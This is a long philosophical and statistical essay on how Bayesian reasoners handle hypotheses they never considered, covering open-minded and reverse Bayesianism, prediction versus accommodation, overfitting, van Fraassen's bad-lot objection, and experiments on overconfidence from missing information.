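An agent that has never thought of a theory has no credence in it to update. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen follows the safety rules and each dish has a 1% chance of infection, or that it does not and the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive. She then thinks for the first time that the test strips may be contaminated and would always give a positive result.

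The five positive results have a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean, 0.00032 if it is dirty, and 1 if the strips are contaminated. If the inspector first divided her credence equally between a clean and a dirty kitchen, conditionalizing on these results makes her almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. Conditionalizing cannot give any credence to contaminated strips, because she has already given all of it to the other two hypotheses.

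The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that agents should reserve some probability for such cases by assigning it to a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of their named hypotheses is true. He did not specify how much. John Earman later described how a new theory could be "shaved off" from the catch-all, taking its initial probability from the reserve and leaving the probabilities of the older hypotheses unchanged. He worried that each new theory would have to start with less probability than the one before, until new theories had no real chance.

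Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism avoids this worry by leaving the size of the reserve indefinite. Normally, their agent ignores the catch-all and reasons as if one of its named hypotheses were true. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent gives it a prior from the reserve, as though it had been on the list from the start, and recalculates its probabilities from the old evidence.

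In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for cases such as the arrival of syphilis in Europe, when people had to allow for a consequence of sex that they had never imagined. The rule adds the new possibilities and scales down all the old credences by the same factor. This keeps their ratios the same, as conditionalization does when it removes possibilities and scales up the remaining credences.

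The table shows what each method does for the inspector. It assumes that one of the three named hypotheses is true.

| Method | What the inspector chooses | Credence in a dirty kitchen | Credence in contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization alone | No credence for the strips | Almost 1 | 0 |
| Reserve with a number | Priors of 0.4 for each kitchen hypothesis and 0.2 in reserve, of which the strips later get 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
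| Open-minded Bayesianism | Equal priors for all three, assigned after the tests | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| Reverse Bayesianism | A present credence of 0.5 for the strips | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In every row, a dirty kitchen remains about three million times as probable as a clean one. The rows differ in how much probability contaminated strips receive and in whether the old evidence affects that amount. Open-minded Bayesianism makes contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen, because they explain the five positive results that much better. The proportional rule in the last row fixes only the ratios among the old hypotheses, so the inspector has to decide for herself how far the five results favour the new one.

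The assumption that one of the named hypotheses is true also matters. In the second row, 0.15 of the inspector's credence is reserved for theories nobody has named, and she can't say how probable those theories make the five results. Her credence in contaminated strips should be only 0.25 if the unnamed theories make the results certain, but 0.997 if they make the results impossible. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their agent can say which of its hypotheses the evidence supports best, but not how probable that hypothesis is outright.

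Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. Suppose a detective knows that a thief lives in a house that she believes has one tenant upstairs and one downstairs. She gives each floor a credence of 1/2. Then she realizes that a second person may live upstairs, and soon confirms it. If she suspects all three equally, the upper floor should now have a credence of 2/3, which changes the ratio between the floors from 1:1 to 2:1. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask how far the Bayesian habit of changing as little as possible extends to possibilities that are new to the agent. In a talk on their joint work, Stefánsson argued that preserving the old ratios is not generally right, and defended a more restricted principle. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani that an agent must work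 out how its old possibilities correspond to the new ones before assigning credences. Schipper (2025) shows that even an agent that is only slightly unsure of its prior may seem to break the rule of keeping the old ratios, because it can switch to a different prior when it becomes aware of a new idea.

### When new hypotheses fit too well

An agent that lets old evidence support new hypotheses needs some protection against hypotheses that fit only because someone made them fit. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that open-minded Bayesians lack this protection. A standard Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will, with probability 1, end up making the right predictions, but an open-minded Bayesian may never do so, even once the true hypothesis is on its list, if other people keep proposing false ones that match all the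 data so far.

Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads on each toss, and an agent is already considering this hypothesis. After ten tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives the observed sequence a probability of 1. The true hypothesis gives a typical sequence a probability of about 0.04. A prior of one in 200 is then enough to give the new hypothesis a credence above 10%, and it may predict tails next. When later tosses refute it, someone can propose another that fits the longer record, which needs an even smaller prior to reach the same credence.

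Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data. They treat it as though it had given those data the same probability as the agent did at the time, so only new data can support it. For the inspector, the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, with a prior of one third, would still have a credence of one third after the five old results. A sixth positive test would raise this to 0.71, and five new ones would raise it to 0.999. With this rule and a limit on new priors, the agent's next-step predictions do converge on the truth. But general relativity would then get no support from Mercury's orbit. That seems wrong, since the theory was not built to fit it.

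A less drastic repair is to assign priors more carefully. Suppose a coin has been tossed ten times, and someone suggests that a hidden mechanism fixed the sequence in advance. A fair coin gives any particular sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while a mechanism set to produce this one gives it a probability of 1. If the agent gives the mechanism a prior of 1%, it might conclude that its credence should now be 91%. But a mechanism could have fixed any of 1,024 sequences, and the person would have proposed whichever one occurred. The prior of 1% has to cover all of them, so each gets about one in 100,000. After the tosses, the credence in the mechanism that matches the record rises to 1%, which was the prior for there being any mechanism at all. The tosses show which sequence a mechanism would have to produce, but they give no reason to think there is one.

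The agent that jumped to 91% made the same kind of error as someone who fits a prior to the data. It used the tosses to choose one version of a hypothesis, then gave that version the credence that belonged to the whole family of versions.

### Whether prediction counts for more

Many scientists and philosophers have thought that a hypothesis gains more support from data it predicted than from data it accommodated, meaning data its author already knew and designed it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Keynes agreed with Mill and explained why prediction seems to add support. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis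 before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger.

Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Howson used an urn of black and white tickets to refute the most extreme opposing view, that such data give no support at all. Someone who draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and finds that 30% are black will conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis is based on the draws, and the draws support it very well.

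But the timing sometimes seems to matter. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes two people who make the same claim about 100 tosses of an ordinary coin. One watches 99 tosses, then reports those results and predicts heads on the last toss. The other predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about even in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

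Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose our initial credence that the predictor has a perfect method of foreseeing tosses is one in a trillion, and that the predictor is otherwise guessing. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. After the 99th toss, the odds are therefore about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 that the predictor has such a method. The person who read back the results would have got them right with or without a reliable method, so the odds remain a trillion to one against that person having one.

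This explanation also implies that prediction should not matter if we already know how reliable each person's method is, except in contrived cases. For example, Maher mentions an experimenter who tosses the coin in advance and uses the result of the last toss to choose which version of the experiment to run. Being asked for predictions would then be evidence about how that toss landed.

Maher finds the same thing in the history of chemistry. Searches for patterns among the elements had a poor reputation before Dmitri Mendeleev. When John Newlands presented a pattern in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. In 1871 Mendeleev used his periodic table of 62 elements to predict three more. Chemists were sceptical until one of the three was discovered. They then became much more confident about the other two, and after the second discovery they expected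 the third. Going from 62 known elements to 64 adds very little to the evidence for a pattern, so Maher concludes that the chemists were responding to the success of the predictions.

Marc Lange changed the coin case so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust the person who read them back almost as much as the one who predicted them. According to Lange, the alternating sequence is clearly a single pattern, so the first 99 results support the claim about the next one. An irregular sequence looks like 100 separate claims joined by "and", so the truth of 99 is no reason to believe the last. A successful prediction makes us think that something connects the claims.

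Roger White compares a theorist to an archer and asks why the theorist chose a theory that fits the data. If she designed it to fit, that fully explains the fit, and we learn nothing about how good her aim is. If she did not, the fit suggests that her way of choosing theories tends to hit the truth. White thinks this matters even to experts who know all the relevant evidence, because nobody can be sure how reliable their own standards of theory choice are.

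White's argument implies only that the volcanologist's success in fitting the forty eruptions is no evidence that she is good at finding true theories, since she set out to fit them. The eruptions may still support her theory directly, as the draws from the urn support the claim about its tickets.

### Setting a parameter and testing a theory

John Worrall thinks the history of a theory matters only as a clue to its logic. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account, once analysed, gives no scientific significance to the order of events and is a less well formulated version of Worrall's own. Worrall holds that a theory usually consists of a core claim and parameters that the core leaves open, and that data needed to set a parameter support the resulting version of the theory only if we already have reason to believe the core.

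Worrall's standard example is the wave theory of light. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it produces bright and dark bands, and a physicist can use the theory to calculate the light's wavelength from their spacing. If we accept that light is a wave, the bands support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength, but they do not support the wave theory itself, because the theory could have fitted a different spacing with a different wavelength. Once the physicist has set the wavelength, the theory also implies what should happen in other experiments, such as one with a single slit. Results from those experiments can support the wave theory itself, whether they are new or old.

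The core of a theory can also have consequences of its own. The planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus could explain this without adjusting anything, because an observer on a moving Earth will see this motion whenever the Earth passes another planet or another planet passes the Earth. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to fit. Astronomers had known about the backward motion since antiquity, so it was old evidence for both theories, but on Worrall's account it gave unconditional support only to Copernicus's.

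Deborah Mayo asks instead how severe a test the hypothesis has passed. A test is severe if the hypothesis, were it false, would probably have failed. This also explains why some hypotheses gain support from the data that produced them. If a teacher calculates that the average test score in a class is 1,100, the claim that the average is 1,100 is bound to fit the scores. Ronald Giere had argued that data cannot support a hypothesis that was going to fit them "no matter what". Mayo replies that this phrase can mean either "whatever the data are" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true". The teacher's procedure would have produced a fitting claim from any scores, but the claim that the average is 1,100 would not have fitted if it were false.

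Mayo's other case is a study of child-rearing that Leslie Kish described in 1959. Researchers compared many features of infant training, such as weaning, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, they would probably have found some even if infant training had no effect. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated pairs, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, about five will, and the chance that none will is under 1%. A hypothesis picked afterwards from the significant pairs has not passed a severe test.

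Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. For the test scores, she asks whether the particular hypothesis would have fitted if it were false. For the correlations, she asks whether the search would have turned up some fitting hypothesis even if there was nothing to find. Mayo replied that both express a single idea. The second question is more useful for the volcanologist. If her search was bound to produce a fitting theory, it did not test the idea behind that theory, even though the finished theory has definite implications about past eruptions and would not fit if they had been different.

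### A curve that fits better and predicts worse

Hitchcock and Sober argue that accommodation is suspect because a theory made to fit known data may also be fitted to the errors in them, which statisticians call overfitting. Most data contain errors, so even a true theory will not match them exactly. A theory that fits more closely than a true one would has probably been overfitted. Someone who predicts data before they exist cannot overfit them.

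Suppose another volcano's eruptions have a true size of 2 units for each decade of quiet before them, and measurements of their size are typically off by 1 unit. The five recorded eruptions followed one, two, three, four and five decades of quiet, and their measured sizes were 2, 5, 5, 8 and 11. A researcher who doesn't know the rule fits increasingly flexible curves to these measurements, minimizing each curve's sum of squared errors. She then uses each curve to predict the size of an eruption after six decades of quiet, whose true size will be 12.

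| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Sum of squared errors | Sum with penalty | Prediction for six decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 46.8 | 48.8 | 6.2 |
| Sloping line | 2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 14.0 |
| Cubic | 4 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The fit improves with each added parameter, and the quartic passes exactly through all five points. But the quartic predicts that the next eruption will be as small as the first, which is the worst prediction in the table. If the researcher also estimated the measurement error from the fit, she would conclude that there was none and be certain of that prediction.

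The fourth column contains a correction named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which Hitchcock and Sober use in their account. When the typical error is 1 unit, the correction adds 2 to the sum for every adjustable number. Each adjustable number lets the curve follow the errors in the record, which lowers the sum by about 1 on average. It also makes the curve worse at predicting new measurements of the same kind, which raises their expected sum by about 1. The correction accounts for both effects, and with it the sloping line correctly scores best.

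The researcher could also hold back some of her data. If she fits the curves to only the first four eruptions, the sloping line predicts 9.5 for the fifth, and the cubic, which passes through all four points, predicts 20. The measured size was 11. This test works even though it uses only old data, because the fifth eruption had no influence on the curves. It would lose much of its value if she tried many kinds of curve and kept whichever predicted the fifth eruption best.

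Neither correction depends on when anyone thought of the curve. The sloping line would deserve the same score if the researcher had drawn it before the first eruption. Knowing that a hypothesis came before the data is useful mainly when we can't tell how much freedom its author had to adjust it.

### What the forty eruptions can support

General relativity had no parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to match Mercury's orbit, so a different orbit would have counted against it. The inspector invented her third hypothesis to explain the five results, but it also had no adjustable parameter. If one of the five tests had been negative, contaminated strips could not have explained the results. The old data can therefore strongly support both hypotheses, provided that their priors were not already raised because they fit those data.

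Suppose the volcanologist's new theory is that magma collects in two connected chambers, with three flow rates left to be set from the data. If a few eruptions are enough to set the rates, the theory could have failed to fit the others, so its success in fitting them supports the idea of two chambers. If she needed a new adjustment for every eruption, the theory could not have failed to fit any of them, and the perfect fit supports only the choice of adjustments.

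She also has to count the ideas she gave up. Suppose a true idea would certainly fit the eruptions that were not needed to set its rates, while a false one would have a 5% chance of fitting them. If the two-chamber idea was her only one and deserved a credence of 0.6 before she considered the fit, a good fit raises it to 0.97. If she instead tried twenty ideas, each deserving a credence of 0.03, and only the two-chamber idea fitted, its credence rises to 0.6. Her credence that one of the twenty is right was 0.6 before she tested them and is still 0.6, because she should expect one accidental fit in twenty if all of them are false.

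The finished theory and its fit to the record could be the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only these cannot tell whether 0.97 or 0.6 is justified. The volcanologist can tell, provided she kept a list of her failed attempts. Both figures also depend on the credence of 0.4 that she reserved for ideas she had not thought of, and she would have been more confident in either case had she not reserved it.

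## Overconfidence from missing hypotheses and missing information

An agent's confidence can exceed its support even when it calculates correctly, because it never considered the right hypothesis. Suppose instruments on the volcano record an unusual pattern of tremors. The volcanologist knows of two possible causes, rising magma and a slipping fault, and gives each a credence of 0.5. The probability of this pattern is 0.02 given rising magma and 0.005 given a slipping fault. When she conditionalizes on the pattern, her credence in rising magma increases to 0.80.

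A colleague then mentions that moving groundwater can also shake the ground, and would produce this pattern with a probability of 0.2. If she had given groundwater a prior of 0.2 from the start and divided the rest equally, she would have reached very different credences:

| Cause | Probability of the tremors | Credence with two causes | Credence with three causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising magma | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
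| Slipping fault | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Moving groundwater | 0.2 | Not considered | 0.80 |

Rising magma is still four times as probable as a slipping fault, so she compared the two correctly. Her mistake was to conclude that rising magma was therefore probably the cause. Even a prior of 0.04 for groundwater, the cause she omitted, would have lowered her credence in rising magma to 0.48.

Both known causes made the tremors improbable, but that alone doesn't show that she missed a cause, because any detailed record is improbable under almost every hypothesis. For example, any particular sequence of ten coin tosses is improbable even if the coin is fair. The low probabilities matter only if some other hypothesis would make the tremors much more probable, and she can't calculate that for a hypothesis she hasn't thought of.

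### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, objects to inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. We can only compare hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so the one we select may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that a hypothesis is probably true because it is better than its rivals, we must already believe that the truth is probably among the candidates.

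The volcanologist can combine the two steps by multiplying. Her credence in rising magma should equal her credence in it supposing that the true cause is either magma or the fault, multiplied by her credence that the true cause is one of those two. With groundwater included, this is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Comparing magma with the fault gives her only the 0.80. Rising magma would be more likely than not only if her credence that her original list contained the true cause were above 0.625.

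One reply van Fraassen considers is that evolution may have given us a talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answers that natural selection favors what succeeded in the past, whereas a new theory has to succeed in the future. Another is that we have no choice but to pick from the theories we have. He agrees that we may have to act on one of them, but denies that we must therefore believe it. For example, a walker who will probably freeze if she spends the night in the mountains may jump over a crevasse without thinking she is likely to reach the other side.

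A more modest reply is that a good explanation is at least more likely to be true than a bad one. Van Fraassen responds that there are probably many theories, mostly unformulated, that explain the evidence as well as our best theory does. These theories contradict one another, so most of them are false. If we know nothing else that favours our own theory, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false group. He thinks this argument contains a mistake, but his diagnosis relies on an approach to knowledge that doesn't accept inference to the best explanation as a rule. He therefore still thinks the argument works against people who accept the rule.

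*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* distinguishes philosophers who attack van Fraassen's argument directly from those who revise the rule, for example by requiring the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, takes the second approach. He would let people infer the best explanation only when they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This rule would have stopped the volcanologist if talking to a colleague was enough to bring up groundwater as an explanation. It seems to protect less against overlooking explanations that are hard to find.

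According to Votsis's review, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in a 2006 book that scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that were about as well confirmed as the theories they accepted. Astronomers who compared explanations of Mercury's orbit in the 1880s, for instance, could not have considered general relativity. Stanford concludes that we should withhold belief from today's fundamental theories. Some of his opponents reply that the successful parts of old theories often survive in later ones, so the historical record gives less reason to doubt those parts.

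Such a record can help an agent decide how much credence to reserve for hypotheses it hasn't thought of. Suppose volcanologists explaining similar tremors in the past had omitted the true cause half the time. A volcanologist who would otherwise have a credence of 0.80 in rising magma should then lower it to about 0.40, even if nobody has yet suggested groundwater as the cause.

### When more data increase false confidence

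More data might be expected to expose a bad list of hypotheses, but they can also make an agent surer of a false one. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, and the agent begins with a credence of one half in each. Every head multiplies the odds on the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by the same number. After any number of tosses, therefore,

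odds on 60% against 40% = 1.5^(heads − tails)

If heads lead by 12, the odds are already about 130 to 1. A lead of about 30 for either side is common in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The table gives the proportion of runs in which the agent ends with a credence above 0.99 in one of its two false hypotheses.

| Tosses | Runs ending above 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
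| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

With enough data, the agent becomes practically certain of one hypothesis every time, and it is equally likely to favour either. Its average final credence in each is still 0.5, so comparing only this average with the starting credence would not reveal a problem.

The agent's reasoning would be correct if the coin had to have one of these two biases, but comparing the tosses with the predictions of each hypothesis shows that it probably has neither. If the 60% hypothesis were true, 1,000 tosses would produce about 600 heads, give or take 15. The agent has seen only 506, yet it is 99% sure of that hypothesis. This result is roughly 64 million times as probable if the coin is fair as it is under the 60% hypothesis. If the agent had given a fair coin a prior of just one in a million, its credence in a fair coin would now be above 0.99.

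The hypothesis closer to the truth eventually wins, but that can take a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 40% hypothesis with one of 42%, which is slightly less wrong than 60%. After 1,000 tosses, the agent still has a credence above 0.99 in the worse hypothesis in 14.8% of runs. The proportion stays above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence occurs only if the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If the agent compares 40% with 42%, the data favour 42%.

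Overstating the precision of the data has a similar effect. Suppose a scale has no bias, but an analyst considers only the hypotheses that it reads too low and that it reads too high, each by some unknown amount. If the analyst knows the size of the random errors, the credence in either hypothesis is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across large sets of weighings, so one hypothesis or the other has a credence above 0.99 in 2% of sets. If the analyst assumes the errors are a third of their real size, Yang and Zhu's formula implies that this happens in 44% of sets.

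When researchers use Bayesian methods to work out from DNA which species are most closely related, the probabilities they get are often suspiciously high. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its preferred family tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Researchers now commonly print these probabilities only when they are below 100%. But the same data can give conflicting trees under different models of how DNA changes. In simulations where three species split from a common ancestor at the same moment, so that no pair is more closely related than another, the method sometimes strongly supports one pairing. Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing nearly equally wrong models may be a major reason for the inflated probabilities, though they have shown this only for simple cases.

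Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which a Bayesian's conclusions get worse as data accumulate. Their model assumed that the typical measurement error was the same everywhere, but it varied. As the sample grew, the Bayesian's credence moved to more complicated models that were further from the truth. They fix this by giving the likelihood a weight below 1, as in some of Richardson's partial updates.

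*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proposes another repair, which is to repeat the analysis on many resampled versions of the data and average the resulting credences. For the coin, each version would be 1,000 tosses drawn at random from the record, with some drawn more than once and others left out. If the record has 506 heads, some versions strongly favour the 60% hypothesis and others strongly favour 40%, so the average credence in 60% falls from 0.99 to about 0.65. This shows that the result could easily have gone the other way, but not that both hypotheses are false.

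The coin problem would disappear if the agent allowed every bias between 0 and 1. From 506 heads it would estimate a bias of 0.506, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) notes that statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian methods for continuous quantities. But any continuous range can be converted into a set of separate hypotheses and vice versa, so the difference between them can't be fundamental. The post concludes that a theory covering both is still missing.

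### Learners that stop producing useful data

An agent whose hypotheses include the truth can still fail to find it if its own choices determine what data it gets. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a firm that chooses how much to spend on advertising in each period and then observes its sales:

sales = baseline + return × spending + random error

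The firm knows that this formula is right and learns about the baseline and the return by conditionalizing. In each period it chooses the spending that maximizes its expected sales minus the cost of the campaign. In the main example, the cost is half the square of the spending, so the best spending equals the estimated return.

Suppose that the baseline and the return are both 10, but the firm estimates the return at 8 and therefore spends 8. Its sales will average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. If it also estimates the baseline at 26, it expects 26 + 8 × 8 = 90, so its sales match its expectations. Many other pairs of estimates fit equally well, like the hypotheses along a ridge in the likelihood. The firm could discover the mistake by spending 6 for a while, because its sales would then average 70 instead of the 74 it expects, but it sees no reason to do so because it thinks 8 is the best amount to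 spend.

Random errors in sales make the firm adjust its estimates, and its spending changes with them, but Kaji and colleagues prove that these changes aren't enough to reveal the true return. A small change in the estimate causes a small change in spending, which produces even less information about the return, so the next change tends to be smaller still. The total information about the return stays finite however long the firm continues. For almost every true baseline and return, the firm ends up with a wrong estimate of the return with probability 1. The result holds for a wide class of rules that adjust an action smoothly as beliefs change. A firm that knows its own rule can work this out before it starts.

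Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 such firms for 5,000 periods each. All had the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in their luck. At the end, 56% overestimated the baseline and underestimated the return, while 44% did the reverse. Kaji and colleagues call the larger group "overconfident" because earlier work used the baseline to represent a person's own ability. In Moore and Healy's terms this is overestimation, not overprecision, because the firms' credences are no more extreme than their evidence supports. Each firm remains uncertain about the return, and that uncertainty stops shrinking when the useful data run out.

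Judging the weight of this evidence by the number of observations can lead to overconfidence. If a firm had varied its spending at random by about one unit, 5,000 periods would have been enough to estimate the return to within about 0.014. Someone who assumed the same precision for a firm that had settled on one level of spending would be badly overconfident. A volcanologist could make this mistake if she placed all her instruments where her theory predicted magma. She might then learn very little from years of readings about whether magma also collects elsewhere.

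### People who hear half the evidence

In the experiments on how people handle missing information, researchers vary what participants know or think about. The results can show how people treat gaps in their evidence, but not how much confidence people gain from reworking a hypothesis until it fits old data, because the researchers do not ask participants to do this.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), students read about six legal disputes and guessed how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments. Some participants also read both sides, while others read only the plaintiff's arguments, only the defendant's, or only the background. The experimenters repeatedly reminded those with partial information that the jurors had seen more. The arguments contained no facts beyond those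 in the background, so participants could have worked out much of what the missing side would say.

Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. A narrower range means more confidence.

| What participants read | Average guess | Average width of range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 votes | 10.8 votes | 4.2 votes |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 votes | 10.5 votes | 4.4 votes |
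| Defendant's side | 9.5 votes | 10.3 votes | 3.6 votes |
| Both sides | 11.3 votes | 11.1 votes | 3.6 votes |

Hearing one side pulled the guesses towards that side. People who heard one side also gave narrower ranges than people who heard both, 10.4 votes on average against 11.1, although their guesses were no more accurate. The difference is small, but people who don't know what one side will argue have an extra source of uncertainty and should give wider ranges. The pull was strongest when both sides had good arguments, which is also when the missing side matters most.

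In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested people who had no warning that anything was missing. The 1,261 participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. The full version contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Each of the other two versions contained the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

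About 88% of people who saw only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read the full version and about 23% of those who saw only the case against. All the groups rated their information about equally adequate. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence in the recommendation averaged 0.71 among people with half the arguments and 0.65 among people with all of them. Some of those with half the arguments then read the rest, and their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had not specified these confidence comparisons in advance, so they are exploratory.

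This study less clearly shows overconfidence. The question had no correct answer to check against, and the article gave participants little reason to suspect that it left out half the arguments. Someone who has seen three arguments for one side and none for the other may reasonably be surer than someone who has seen three for each. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that participants would keep their first recommendation, but those who then read the missing arguments in a second article recommended merging about as often as those who had seen everything at once. Brenner and colleagues' result is better evidence of faulty judgment, because their participants knew that they had heard only one side.

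A small amount of knowledge can also discourage people from looking for more. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 students to diagnose imaginary patients, choosing among four illnesses as new symptoms appeared. One group had no medical information. Another studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. In a second experiment, the same students could choose after each diagnosis whether to see more symptoms. Overconfidence in the table is average confidence minus the percentage of correct diagnoses.

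| Access to the sheet | Overconfidence, first experiment | Overconfidence, second experiment | Wanted more after the first symptoms | Wanted more after the next symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | 19 points | 60% | 45% |
| Five minutes | 33 points | 31 points | 42% | 33% |
| Throughout | 6 points | 12 points | 60% | 61% |

The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more symptoms. In the first experiment, their diagnoses were correct about 9 percentage points less often than those of students with no sheet, which accounts for about half of the 17-point gap in overconfidence between the two groups. In the second experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly, so the gap came mainly from higher confidence.

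These results come from 30 or fewer students per group, and Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data. Besides knowing more, the students who kept the sheet had the advantage of not having to rely on memory. Still, the pattern resembles the advertising firm's problem, in that someone who already feels sure stops collecting the data that could correct the mistake.

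### Asking people what they don't know

If people become too confident because they overlook missing information, reminding them of it should reduce their overconfidence. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017) tested this with general-knowledge questions. In Study 2, 254 participants answered eight questions with four options each. Before stating their confidence, some wrote down two missing pieces of information that would have helped them choose. Others wrote two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right, an older technique called considering the alternative. The rest did neither.

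In Study 3, 250 participants answered ten two-option questions without help and then ten more with one of the two prompts. The researchers drew the questions at random from a large collection to avoid favoring unusually misleading ones.

| Study and prompt | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Study 2, alternatives | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
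| Study 2, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Study 3, before listing alternatives | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| Study 3, after listing alternatives | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |
| Study 3, before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| Study 3, after listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence in both studies by lowering confidence. In Study 2, considering alternatives left confidence unchanged but improved the answers, perhaps because it led some people to reject a wrong choice. That improvement did not recur in Study 3. The difference in overconfidence between the two prompts was not statistically significant in either study, although listing unknowns looks like the better technique.

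A prompt that made everyone less confident would be of limited use, because it would make well-calibrated people underconfident. Walters and colleagues therefore divided the topics in Study 3 into those where people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in food, and those where they were not, such as the life expectancy of countries. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on the first group of topics and made no significant difference on the second. The evidence that the prompt worked better on the first group was suggestive but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

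### Three explanations compared

Walters and colleagues attribute overconfidence to neglect of unknowns. People judge by the evidence they have and don't allow enough for what is missing. If they did, their credences would move closer to the ones they would hold with no information, which is one half for each answer to a question with two options.

McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, instead proposes that overconfidence comes from neglecting alternatives. People judge how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they are considering, but not how well it fits the rival. Suppose each of two hypotheses, taken separately, deserves a confidence of 0.8, and we then learn that exactly one of them is true. Confidence in each should fall to 0.5, but someone who considers only one will still say 0.8.

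In McKenzie's simulation of thousands of pairs of rival hypotheses, ignoring the rival produced overconfidence on average. Someone who says 0.7 while ignoring the rival is too confident if the rival, judged separately, deserves more than 0.3, and not confident enough if it deserves less. The separate confidences in the simulation varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.99, so the rival usually deserved more than 0.3 in such a case and the errors did not cancel. Average overconfidence was zero when the simulated judge took full account of the rival, 3.7 points when it took partial account, and 11.8 points when it ignored the rival.

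McKenzie also reanalysed experiments in which students learned about two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis. One group learned to tell the two apart. The other learned to distinguish each illness from good health. Everyone then heard that all further patients had exactly one of the two. When a patient had all four possible symptoms, which fitted both illnesses equally well, the first group gave each illness a probability of about 50%, while the second gave each about 80%. For a patient with no symptoms, the second group gave each illness only about 15%.

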